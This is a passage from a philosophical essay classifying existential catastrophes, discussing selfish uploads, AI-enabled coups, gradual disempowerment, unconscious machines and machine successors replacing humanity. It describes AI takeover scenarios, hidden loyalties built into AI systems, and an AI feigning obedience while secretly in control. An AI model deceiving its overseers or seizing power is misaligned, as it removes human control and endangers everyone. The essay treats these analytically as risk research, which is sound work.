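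Bostrom classes this as a shriek because the posthuman world might then reflect "one particular egoistical upload's preferences", and so contain only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable. The upload is posthuman, as a shriek requires. A single mind is hardly a society, but uploads can copy themselves almost instantly, so there could soon be billions of people who were all once the same person. Even if everyone else stays human for ever, this isn't a crunch, because one person became posthuman before shutting the others out.

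An upload that takes over the world could be a catastrophe even if the uploading succeeded and preserved the original person's memories and values. Suppose the person loved sailing and disliked crowds. The upload might fill the galaxy with quiet oceans and be very happy there. These values might have been harmless in someone with ordinary power, but the upload's control of the galaxy would keep everyone else from using it for what they value.

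### If the upload's values change

Repeated self-modification might also change what the upload wants. Bostrom's 2002 scenario describes the upload becoming more intelligent but doesn't describe its values changing. If each redesign independently has a 99% chance of leaving those values intact, the chance that they remain intact after a hundred redesigns is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

An upload that knew this would have a reason to test each new version before switching to it, because a version with different aims would do less to achieve its present ones. But people don't know exactly what they value, so the upload might not know what to test for. It might remove a slow and apparently useless process that had made it feel sorry for others, and the new version might see no reason to restore the process. A change could also be for the better, as when a jealous person removes their jealousy.

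### Rule by a small group

Bostrom's list of shrieks also includes a posthuman world ruled by an intolerant government, perhaps one acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions. Its citizens might live for ten thousand years and understand physics far better than we do, but have to spend nearly all that time in worship. The rulers may be unselfish and believe that they are saving everyone.

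Bostrom suggests that a small group could set up such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. The machine would do what its owners wanted, so any harm would come from them and not from a programming mistake. Bostrom says that whether the result would be a catastrophe depends on the owners' values.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a few people, or just one, might seize control of a country using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. AI that could do all their jobs would remove this check on power. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him personally. The chief executive of an AI company might order its AI engineers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation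 of systems, which would pass it on to later generations until some of them were running an army. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to break into military robots or build new ones in secret. The plotters in these scenarios wouldn't need to control every soldier or robot, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

After the coup, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI. If the country was far enough ahead, its ruler might gain control of the rest of the world and use AI to keep it indefinitely. Such lasting control of the world could turn a coup into an existential catastrophe. Forethought thinks governments and developers could make the danger very small if they soon started auditing systems for hidden loyalties, sharing the best systems among several independent groups, and making sure that no one person directed enough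 military AI to stage a coup.

Forethought was writing about AI much more advanced than any that existed in April 2025. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that a small group might not need overwhelming force if it could disrupt important computer systems at the right moment. This is better evidence about coups than about shrieks, because disrupting a government is much easier than ruling the world forever.

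The announcement of Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong claimed that preventing a human takeover would be worth a lot of effort even if it were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people were working on the problem. A commenter objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build more powerful systems. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy 10% of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20%, the expected loss is 20%, and a human takeover that removed this danger would reduce the loss to 10%.

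Another commenter replied that the two dangers aren't independent. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power and then hand it over. If it does, the AI was probably obedient, and an AI takeover was never very likely. In that case the coup destroys 10% of the value while barely reducing the risk of an AI takeover. The AI might also be disobedient but let a human believe he is in charge for as long as that is useful to it.

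The 10% figure was only a supposition. A loss of that size would not be an existential catastrophe by either of the thresholds Greaves suggests, so anyone who thinks a permanent coup would be one must expect the ruler to waste much more of the future.

### Whether a human past makes a ruler better

There are some reasons to expect a human ruler to be worse than a machine, and Davidson (2025) leans towards that view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, though he calls his note rough. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI systems for being honest and kind. A person who seizes the world may well be unusually self-obsessed or callous. People also sometimes hurt others out of revenge or sadism, which a machine with alien goals would have no reason to do.

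Davidson also gives reasons to think AI takeover would be worse. If an AI has taken over, its developers failed to make it accept human control, so they may also have failed to give it good values. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, where the rewards favor productivity over kindness. An AI might also use the future for something almost worthless to us. A human ruler who already has everything would have less reason to mistreat anyone. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people on the forum had previously concluded that human rule was probably better on average.

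The point about who seizes power applies less clearly to an upload. A coup leader has to want power enough to plot for it, but the first upload might be a dying volunteer whom scientists chose for medical reasons. Still, in Bostrom's scenario, the upload decides to keep everyone else out, which a generous volunteer would be less likely to do.

A human past is useful information about a successor, but it doesn't make the successor worthy. An upload would probably understand friendship and music better than a machine designed to calculate digits of pi, but it would also remember the people who had humiliated it and might still resent them.

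### A kind upload, a selfish one and a cruel one

Suppose the future had an expected value of 100 before an upload took over. A kind upload might prevent wars, cure diseases and leave people free to upload themselves or stay as they were. If that left a future worth 95, or even 120, it would be no catastrophe, even though one mind had all the power. But a kind upload could still cause a catastrophe if it were badly mistaken. It might conclude that uploading kills the original person, regard itself as a mere copy, and forbid uploading to protect everyone. If it was wrong, people could lose as much as they would under an upload that cared only about itself.

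A selfish upload need not cause a catastrophe either. It might keep 10% of the galaxies and let other people do as they liked with the rest, leaving a future worth about 90. The essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that a person who controlled artificial superintelligence (ASI) could make everyone else rich at almost no personal cost, and asks how many galaxies one person could enjoy alone.

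What the upload lets others do with their share also matters. Suppose it gave them 90% of the galaxies but never let anyone else live on a computer. On Bostrom's 2013 estimates, minds on computers would account for nearly all the years of life the universe could hold, so a totalist would say the upload had still taken nearly everything. Someone who thinks value has a low upper limit might be satisfied with this, as long as the upload kept its word.

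A cruel upload could be worse than painless extinction, because the world it left could have negative value. A machine that wanted only to calculate might kill people for their atoms, but it would have no reason to keep them alive and in pain, whereas an upload with a grudge might. The outcome in this case would be so bad because uploading had preserved the original person's memories and values, which sounds like the best thing about it.

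### Whether concentrated power is itself the loss

A single center of power isn't enough to make a shriek if a kind upload can rule without causing a catastrophe. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organization. He notes that this could be a democratic world government with a great variety of groups and individuals inside it. He also suggests that a singleton may be the only way to stop competition from gradually destroying the things we value.

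People judging a takeover before knowing the ruler's character would be in a worse position. If there were a 60% chance that the ruler would leave a future worth 90, a 30% chance of one worth 0, and a 10% chance of one worth −100, the expected value would be 44. The takeover would be an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. If the ruler later turned out to be kind, it would be more natural to say that everyone had survived a terrible risk.

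Dividing the universe among ten such rulers wouldn't by itself raise the average. If value is proportional to resources, each tenth would have an expected value of 4.4, and the total would still be 44. Division makes the outcome less variable, but it raises the average only if the rulers restrain or learn from one another, or if people can leave a bad ruler for a better one, and it lowers the average if the rulers go to war.

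*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* treats war as a greater danger than concentrated power, because AI that can improve itself and invent weapons is "like a gun that can turn into a nuke". It gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good results if one person has secure control, and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones. On this view, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, could ask it for the truth and wouldn't need anyone's labor, unlike past rulers, who feared their rivals, listened to flatterers and grew rich at their subjects' expense. People also tend to become better when they are secure, on this view, so such a ruler might grow kinder over the centuries.

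No one has ever held power of that kind, so the evidence is indirect, and some of it is thin. The essay's main historical example is Russian serfdom, which the writer knows about only from asking AI models. The estimate is also less comforting than it looks, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a good one. A 95% chance of a future worth 95 and a 5% chance of one worth −2,000 would have an expected value of about −10. Another danger, which the essay itself lists, is that a basically good ruler might fail to recognize that some AI systems are conscious and never correct the mistake. If power were shared, someone else might correct it.

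The analysis so far treats power as important only for what the ruler does with it. Forethought also objects to a coup in its own right, as wholly illegitimate. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could count it as part of the value of the future, in which case even the kindest ruler would reduce that value. If self-government makes up a fifth of the total, a perfectly kind ruler would still leave 80% of the value, well short of an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. Only someone who thinks self-government makes up more than half would have to call every permanent ruler an existential catastrophe.

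### How far away a human upload is

Nobody has uploaded any animal in Bostrom's sense, and a human upload is a long way off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent something. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

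Zanichelli and colleagues describe the following progress up to September 2025.

| Animal | Map of the wiring between neurons | What computer models can do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | Reproduce basic behavior in a simulated body and environment |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord | Predict neural responses and the function of circuits for feeding and grooming |
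| Larval zebrafish | Images of the whole brain, which researchers are still tracing and checking | Reproduce particular abilities, such as responses to visual motion |
| Mouse | A cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons | Represent detailed pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About a cubic millimeter of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, with 104 fully checked neurons | Run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain, as a test of the computers |

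The fly models are impressive, but they are not uploaded flies. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites a *Verge* article from the same year headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

A wiring map doesn't show how each neuron behaves, so researchers also need recordings of living brains. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals. Emulating a human would therefore require working out much of the brain's activity from the structure of dead tissue, which nobody knows how to do. Most models also leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits behave. An emulation that copied the wiring but got this chemistry wrong might share a person's memories without sharing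 their values, in which case it would not be a successful upload by Bostrom's definition.

The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly from a very high level. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that human checking would add $7–21 billion. Newer AI methods have brought the cost of checking cubic-millimeter samples down to about the cost of imaging them. Zanichelli and colleagues put the total cost per neuron at roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, down from $16,500 for the first worm map. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes.

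The emulation would also be hard to run, because even simplified models of mammal brains strain the memory of present computers and the connections between processors. The first human upload might think more slowly than the person it came from. It couldn't become superhuman in a week unless someone gave it far more hardware, and in the meantime other people might upload themselves.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". One of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report, so this estimate isn't independent. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the hope that emulations could arrive early enough to multiply the work of trusted people while others are developing superintelligence. Bostrom's scenario, as he wrote it, requires AI to stay below human level until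 emulation arrives. If powerful AI comes first and speeds up brain research, the first upload will wake up in a world that already has an AI more intelligent than it is, and whoever controls that AI would have a better chance than the upload of taking over the world.

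## A civilization that loses its values or its consciousness

A civilization could lose nearly everything of value without a selfish upload or anyone else taking control. This can happen gradually, in what Bostrom calls a whimper, the fourth of his 2002 classes of existential risk. He would leave whimpers caused by hostile aliens to future generations, but he thinks people should already take those caused by competition seriously, because near-term choices might start a process that nobody could stop later.

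### Losing share and dying out

In an appendix to the 2002 paper, Bostrom outlines in eleven steps how competition could cause a whimper. He calls the outline a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof. Humans evolve slowly because their generations are long, but uploads and other machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and could redesign themselves as soon as they foresaw that they would otherwise fall behind. Some would be "hobbyists", who spend part of their resources on unproductive activities, so minds without hobbies would grow faster. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a neighboring society without such a tax would then outgrow it. Bostrom therefore thinks the only way to prevent this may be a singleton, which could set the same rules everywhere.

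Evolution has already produced beings who love to play, but that doesn't guarantee that future minds will do things we value. Bostrom suggests that play was presumably useful to our ancestors, and that we happen to value it. The activities useful to future minds might be ones we would find pointless.

If nobody can take what belongs to the hobbyists, they could own a shrinking fraction of everything while still getting richer. Otherwise, more efficient competitors could take the resources the hobbyists need to survive, until none of them are left. Bostrom thinks it would be hard to enforce property rights almost perfectly across cosmic distances.

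Suppose two populations of machine minds start out equal in size. One spends part of its income on music and grows by 2% a year, while the other spends nothing on music and grows by 3%. The slower population's share of the total after t years is

1.02ᵗ / (1.02ᵗ + 1.03ᵗ)

| Years | Music lovers (start = 1) | Others (start = 1) | Music lovers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 19.2 | 27% |
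| 500 | About 20,000 | About 2.6 million | 0.8% |

After 500 years, the number of music lovers has grown about twenty-thousandfold. Nobody has harmed them, but fewer than one mind in a hundred cares about music. A tax that slowed the others' growth by one percentage point a year would have kept the two populations equal.

Bostrom says only that falling behind would be a whimper if the lost potential were great enough. The reachable part of the universe is finite. If it were unlimited, the music lovers could always expand further, and it would be hard to say what they had lost. At 3% a year, a population would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁸ in ten thousand years, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growth at anything like these rates must therefore end fairly soon, and if property is secure, each population's lasting share depends on what it holds when growth ends.

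Suppose the future would be worth 100 if the music lovers ended up with everything, and that the other population creates nothing of value. If growth stops after 100 years, the future is worth about 27, which is an existential catastrophe at Greaves's 50% threshold but not at her 90% one. If growth stops after 500 years, the future is worth less than 1, which is a catastrophe at both. If life without music were instead worth half as much as life with it, the future would be worth about 50 when growth stops after 500 years, right at the lower threshold.

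Patient hobbyists might avoid falling behind. They could give up music, grow as fast as anyone until the free resources ran out, and then take it up again. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom notes that it may be best to save most resources anyway until the universe is older and colder, when some computations will take less energy. But these hobbyists would have to stay fond of music through a long period when it did nothing for them. If a few of their copies stopped caring about it and used slightly fewer resources to preserve old tastes, those copies would spread.

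A race to settle space could also destroy resources, not just redistribute them. Settlers who put everything into launching more probes would spread fastest, and they might use up one star system after another just to reach the next one first.

These processes lead to what Bostrom calls ephemeral realization, "a flash of value, followed by perpetual dusk or darkness". For example, humanity might miss its last chance to form a singleton and reach maturity with divisions that are bound to split it into rival factions. The good period could still seem very long to the people living in it. But Bostrom expects a mature civilization to need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use, so ten million splendid years at the beginning would be a tiny part of what was possible.

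### Value drift and moral growth

All of this measures the loss by our own values, which have changed a great deal. A Roman who owned slaves and enjoyed gladiator fights might have despaired of a future without either, yet hardly anyone now thinks that banning them destroyed humanity's potential. Bostrom hoped that our values would improve on the way to technological maturity, so he can't treat every change in them as damage.

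One way to tell whether a change in values is growth or loss is to look at how it happens. If minds who know both music and some new art come to prefer the new art, they may have learned something. But music can also become rare without anyone changing their mind about it, because the minds who love it leave fewer copies of themselves. That would happen however valuable music is, and a process that doesn't depend on what is good can improve our values only by luck. This test isn't conclusive, since people can also reason their way into a mistake.

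In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who fear the values of future AI should, by the same reasoning, fear all of their descendants. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Hanson paraphrases the book, knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind does little to help us predict what it will want in new circumstances. Few people observing our ancestors could have predicted that humans would enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. A powerful AI might similarly come to want something its developers never expected, and kill us to get it.

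Hanson replies that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. By the same reasoning, we could divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a much bigger "them", and we should expect the bigger group to kill us because it will be stronger and we can't predict what it will want. He thinks the argument proves far too much. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a post on his blog, he adds that human values and ways of thinking have changed enormously through history and would keep changing without AI, perhaps much faster than before.

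According to the essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, we would be justified in fearing future AIs more than future humans only if we thought AIs were more likely to kill people and take their property, or more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both, so he regards the extra fear as mere favoritism towards our own group.

People have told him that AI could change much faster than we do. He answers that human culture can also change quickly, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter more than how much the creatures involved have experienced. Others say that human desires are harder to mold than those of AI, but he thinks culture makes us quite easy to mold too.

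He may be underrating biology. People have believed in very different gods and governments, but nearly everywhere they have wanted food, company and safety for their children, and a machine need not want any of these. His argument is stronger for posthumans, because biology would no longer constrain the desires of an upload that could edit them, even if the upload had once been human.

Another reply, in *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, is that earlier humans wouldn't approve of losing their values either. Even if nearly all our descendants will drift away from what we care about, this could be a reason to try harder to influence human descendants rather than to relax about machines. How the change happens also matters. If values drift slowly, each generation can live out its life and raise the next, whereas if a machine kills everyone, the killing is a further wrong. But the result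 can be an existential catastrophe either way, because a future that becomes worthless over a million years has still lost nearly all its potential.

Hanson also doubts that joy is rare, that training tells us nothing about what a mind will later want, and that we can influence our successors only at the start. In the forum discussion of Hanson's post, Falk Lieder argued that our taste for sucralose was predictable because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and something new that resembles sugar can set them off. Erich Grunewald answered that this explanation might work for sweeteners but not for poetry, chess or monasticism. Both could be right, since developers might be able to predict that a system will come to want some strange things but not which ones.

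Another commenter quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compared AI to dogs. Most dogs are friendly because people decide which dogs breed, and AI developers likewise keep the systems that customers like and try to correct the ones that behave badly. This resembles the directed evolution that Bostrom thought might prevent a whimper. But people have also bred dogs to fight, so selection works only if people choose good traits, and only while they remain in charge of it.

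People may select for things they don't want for their own sake. In the post *Tales from the Drift Wars*, someone named Katja tells Hanson that she wouldn't mind coming to like different foods but wouldn't want to stop caring about having food she likes. When Hanson asks for an example of a worrying change, she suggests AIs that just want to make a profit. He points out that people already want to make a profit. But most people want profit so that they can buy something else. Minds that wanted it for its own sake might build an enormous economy and have no use for anything it produced.

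### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how something like this might begin with ordinary businesses and governments. The argument doesn't require any AI system to plot against people, or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and partly, less obviously, because none of these systems can function without people. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century because firms need them, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human workers will lose to firms that don't. People will then have less money, and so less influence over what the economy produces.

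A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their people. Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually declined along with them, but it could survive without human followers if AI systems could spread it among themselves.

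Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, similar to Bostrom's distinction between falling behind and dying out. In the relative version, people may be richer than ever because they own shares or receive a basic income, but almost all economic activity serves purposes other than theirs. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the relative version an enormous loss of human potential.

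Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies growing rich from AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. This would make it harder for people to use their governments to stop what was happening, even if they noticed it. If governments did tax AI and share out the proceeds, people would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

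The oil states provide some evidence for this, but it isn't conclusive. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found any. That suggests rules protecting people's influence would work best if governments adopted them while they still needed their citizens.

Making every AI system do what its owner wants would not necessarily solve the problem either, because competition can push owners to ask for things that leave everyone worse off. If a manager tells an AI to cut costs and it replaces the staff, it has done what it was asked. Every other manager may then have to give the same order, even if all of them would prefer a world in which people still had jobs.

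*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is a weakness, because if millions of people lost their incomes, the resulting slump or unrest might stop companies from investing in better AI long before humans were powerless. But an interruption might only delay the process unless people used the time to change the incentives behind it.

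Kulveit and colleagues judge social systems by how well they satisfy what humans want, and treat the permanent disempowerment of humans as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's species-neutral definition, however, would also count the AI systems as Earth-originating intelligent life, so humans could lose all their influence without an existential catastrophe if the machines used the future well. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy devoted to calculations that humans can't understand and to "human-irrelevant goals", but such goals aren't necessarily worthless. A civilization of happy machine mathematicians would fit that description, although the people it had pushed aside would still have a serious complaint.

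The argument therefore also needs the premise that an economy run by machines would probably contain little of value. There is some reason to believe this, since competition would spread whichever machines did the most work for the least cost, whether or not they enjoyed it or felt anything at all. In the 2002 appendix, Bostrom mentions the possibility that the successful activities of the future won't involve any consciousness.

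### Machines that experience nothing

Bostrom takes up that possibility in the 2013 paper. He imagines that machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but that the machines, as people have built them, aren't conscious. He uses "consciousness" to mean phenomenal experience, such as the feeling of pain or the smell of coffee. The machines might govern themselves, build telescopes and write symphonies without experiencing any of it. Bostrom says this future might be "very wealthy and capable, yet in a relevant sense uninhabited".

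He classes it as an unconsummated realization, in which a civilization develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. If the machines had been conscious at first, and competition had gradually replaced them with cheaper ones that weren't, it would be an ephemeral realization instead, even though the final state could be identical.

This kind of failure can also be partial. There might be some conscious minds, but far fewer than the same resources could have supported, or vast numbers of minds that are much less happy than they could have been. Bostrom also includes a future full of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient, which he doesn't name but which might be friendship or knowledge of the truth. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters would deny that anything was missing.

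Bostrom says only that an unconscious civilization would "arguably" contain no morally relevant beings. Someone who thinks a beautiful proof is valuable even if nobody ever experiences its beauty might see some worth in the machines' work. Greaves's concept of existential catastrophe doesn't assume that only welfare counts, since she allows that a large enough loss of value unconnected to welfare could in principle qualify. But to deny that the outcome is a catastrophe, the person who values the proof would have to think that unexperienced achievements could make up a large part of what the future might have been worth.

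People might find it hard to notice such a catastrophe as it happened. Each replacement might seem minor on its own, and the economy could keep growing throughout. Machines trained on human writing might talk about their feelings whether or not they had any. Once the last conscious being had died, perhaps nobody would be left with any reason to put things right.

### "Intelligent" and "sentient" life

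If machines can count as life, Earth-originating intelligent life survives in the unconscious machines, which would easily meet Bostrom's standard of intelligence. The outcome can still be an existential catastrophe, but only because the potential for something valuable is lost, so Bostrom classifies it as flawed realization rather than extinction.

Under Greaves's definition, extinction is avoided only if the surviving life is sentient as well as intelligent. Replacing all conscious beings with unconscious machines therefore counts as extinction, however intelligent the machines are. This classification doesn't require us to judge the worth of the machines' work, but someone still has to determine whether they are sentient. The decision to require sentience also reflects a value judgment.

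Greaves points out a drawback of the addition in a footnote. She ultimately wants large numbers of beings to live very well throughout the long future. Intelligent, sentient successors who spread through the universe could bring this about, but so could non-sentient AI. If such AI replaced humanity and then created many beings of some other kind with very good lives, she says, this "need not constitute an existential catastrophe".

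| What is left after humans | Has intelligent life gone extinct? | Has intelligent, sentient life gone extinct? | Is most of the possible welfare lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machines that only run factories | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unconscious machines that look after vast numbers of contented animals | No | Yes, if the animals aren't intelligent | Not if the animals' lives are good enough |
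| Unconscious machines that later create clever, happy people | No | Yes, until the new people exist | No, if there are enough of them |

Suppose the machines spend a million years building homes on other planets before they create anyone to live there. No intelligent, sentient life from Earth would exist during that time, but the delay would hardly affect the total value of the future. Bostrom makes a similar point about technological maturity in general, saying that even several million years would be a brief delay if a civilization eventually put most of its resources to nearly the best use.

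Someone watching the machines take over wouldn't know whether they were going to create anyone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will, and that the future is worth 100 if they do and nothing if they don't. If the future's expected value was 100 before the takeover, it falls to 20, which is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. If the machines then create a galaxy of happy people, it rises from 20 to 100. In Greaves's terms, that would be a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

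The 20% is invented, and the real chance would depend on the machines' goals. It might be high if their makers had told them to fill the galaxy with good lives. But machines that had merely won a long competition to run factories cheaply would have no reason to create anyone, and any that used resources to make other beings happy would fall behind the rest, as the music lovers did.

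## Better successors that replace humanity

Suppose the machines that come after us are conscious, and their lives are better than ours. They have close friends, make music, do science because they enjoy it, and rarely suffer. They settle other stars and flourish for billions of years, but there are no humans among them.

The machines could replace humanity peacefully. People might gradually stop having children, partly because they enjoy the machines' company. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about thirty-three generations, or roughly a thousand years. The last human would die of old age among machine friends. Alternatively, the same machines could kill everyone in a single night and then live exactly the same lives as in the peaceful case.

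Bostrom's 2002 paper doesn't discuss a worthy successor, meaning one that replaces humanity and realizes a large part of the value the future could hold. We have to infer a verdict on these two stories from the wording of its definitions. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that humanity could turn itself into another species without a catastrophe, but he was talking about our own descendants. Greaves makes the same claim about replacement by artificial intelligence, which "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view" as long as the newcomers are intelligent and sentient.

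### Neither version clearly fits the 2002 classes

| Class | What it requires | Peaceful version | Violent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life suddenly goes extinct | Slow, and intelligent life survives in the machines | Sudden, but intelligent life survives in the machines |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Human life ends | Human life ends |
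| Shriek | Posthumanity achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | The machines achieve a great deal | The machines achieve a great deal |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually loses the things we value | The machines keep them | The machines keep them |

Bostrom comes close to the peaceful version in two remarks. He left a gradual loss of human fertility off his list of bangs because he thought it too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He also thought it unlikely that people would stop reproducing altogether, which is what supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hope for. He doesn't consider in either remark what would follow if a successor were there to carry on.

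Bostrom doesn't say what is desirable, so someone who thinks a desirable future must include human beings could call both versions shrieks, however happy the machines were.

His formal definition is clearer, and neither version is an existential catastrophe under it, because Earth-originating intelligent life survives with its potential undiminished. His grid of scope and intensity is harder to apply. If the population at risk includes our successors, as his wording suggests, the killing is terminal for the humans but does not harm the machines. It then resembles his example of a local terminal risk, the genocide of one people while others survive.

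Calling the murder of eight billion people local would be grotesque, though the comparison with genocide seems right. We could instead call it global because it affects every human being, but that would put it in the cell for existential risks even though it doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of one.

### A disaster of another kind

Greaves considers whether an event should count as a catastrophe only because of the harm it contains. This criterion works fairly well for the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, since the deaths it caused are part of what we mean by the tsunami. She argues that it fails for existential catastrophes because most of the value they destroy would have been spread across the whole future of humanity.

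In the violent replacement, nearly all the harm happens in one night, and the rest of the future goes well. The killing would be the worst atrocity in history, and a monstrous wrong whatever came after it. But it would not be an existential catastrophe, because that term is about what becomes of the future.

No adjustment to the threshold in Greaves's test would change this. If each of eight billion victims lost forty years of life, the total loss would be 3.2 × 10¹¹ years. Bostrom's 2013 estimate for minds running on computers was at least 10⁵⁴ years, so the loss would be less than one part in 10⁴². Under maxipok, both versions are "okay" outcomes. Someone who followed only this rule would have no reason to prefer the peaceful version, so people who use it need another principle that forbids murder.

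The violent version is also less believable than the peaceful one. Our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so machines that left us the Sun and its planets would give up at most about a hundred-billionth of it. Machines that killed everyone to avoid so small a loss would have to care almost nothing about us, and it would be surprising if they were kind and thoughtful in every other way. They might instead kill out of fear that humans would attack them or build a rival, but beings so much more capable than us could probably protect themselves by gentler means.

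Someone who watched such a takeover would have good reason to doubt that the machines were worthy. Suppose, with invented figures, that good and bad machines were equally likely beforehand, that good ones would kill everyone 1% of the time, and that bad ones would do so 60% of the time. After the killing, the probability that the machines were good would be

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.60) ≈ 1.6%

On Greaves's preferred reading of expected value, the killing would largely be a sign of a catastrophe that began earlier, when people built the machines or lost control of them. The killing would have removed anyone who might have stopped the machines, but it wouldn't have made the machines bad.

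### People who are alive now

Bostrom left open whether a desirable posthuman world must contain as many as possible of the people now living. If it must, the violent replacement is a shriek. But so is the peaceful one, if everyone alive today dies of old age along the way, and so is a smooth transition in which humans themselves become posthuman two centuries from now. Bostrom's suggestion therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with the killing, because people who die of old age are missing from the posthuman world just as the machines' victims are.

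The suggestion favors particular people rather than humans as such, so it doesn't protect the species either. If everyone alive today uploaded themselves and had no more biological children, *Homo sapiens* would end, but all of today's people would still be there.

Another difficulty is that "currently alive" refers to different people at different times. Bostrom was writing about the people of 2002, and his smooth transition eighty years later would come too late for nearly all of them. Somebody born in 2050 could live through the same transition and regard it as a triumph, and both generations could be applying the same standard correctly.

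Giving present people this much importance would also be a reason to hurry the transition. Suppose the future has a value of 100, half of which depends on present people living to see it, and that half declines evenly to zero over eighty years as they die. Each year of delay then reduces that value by 0.625, so a year spent making the transition safer would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Almost any improvement in safety would justify the wait for somebody who cares only about the total value over billions of years.

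A more direct objection to the killing is that it violates people's rights. If every person has a right not to be killed, and benefits to others don't cancel that right, then the machines may not kill us, however good their lives would be. Few people would accept that a happy family may kill a less happy one and take its house. The same reasoning applies before any machine exists. A developer who builds a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone endangers eight billion people without asking them, and the good life the system might have afterwards doesn't excuse that.

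One reply is that rights of this kind can't belong to humans alone. If the machines are conscious and want to live, they presumably have a right not to be killed too, and we couldn't switch them off just because we were worried about our place in history. That is a good reason to think hard before creating them. But their right not to be killed wouldn't entitle them to take our lives, and machines that don't exist yet have no right to be created.

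Appeals to rights also provide little objection to the peaceful version, as long as people really do choose it. But voluntary extinction requires nearly everyone to make the same choice in every generation. If 99% of people decided against having children but the other 1% formed a population of 80 million that grew by 1% a year, there would be eight billion people again in less than five hundred years. If humans did disappear over a thousand years, we should suspect that they hadn't chosen it freely, for example because machines had bid up the price of land until couples could no longer afford a home with room for children.

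On a person-affecting view, killing everyone also differs from replacing humanity through a freely chosen decline. The killing harms eight billion particular people, and on the strictest version of the view, the good lives of machines that would otherwise never have existed do not make up for this. The decline might harm nobody. Many people would find even that ending sad, but they must be relying on some other value.

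### Arguments for welcoming machine successors

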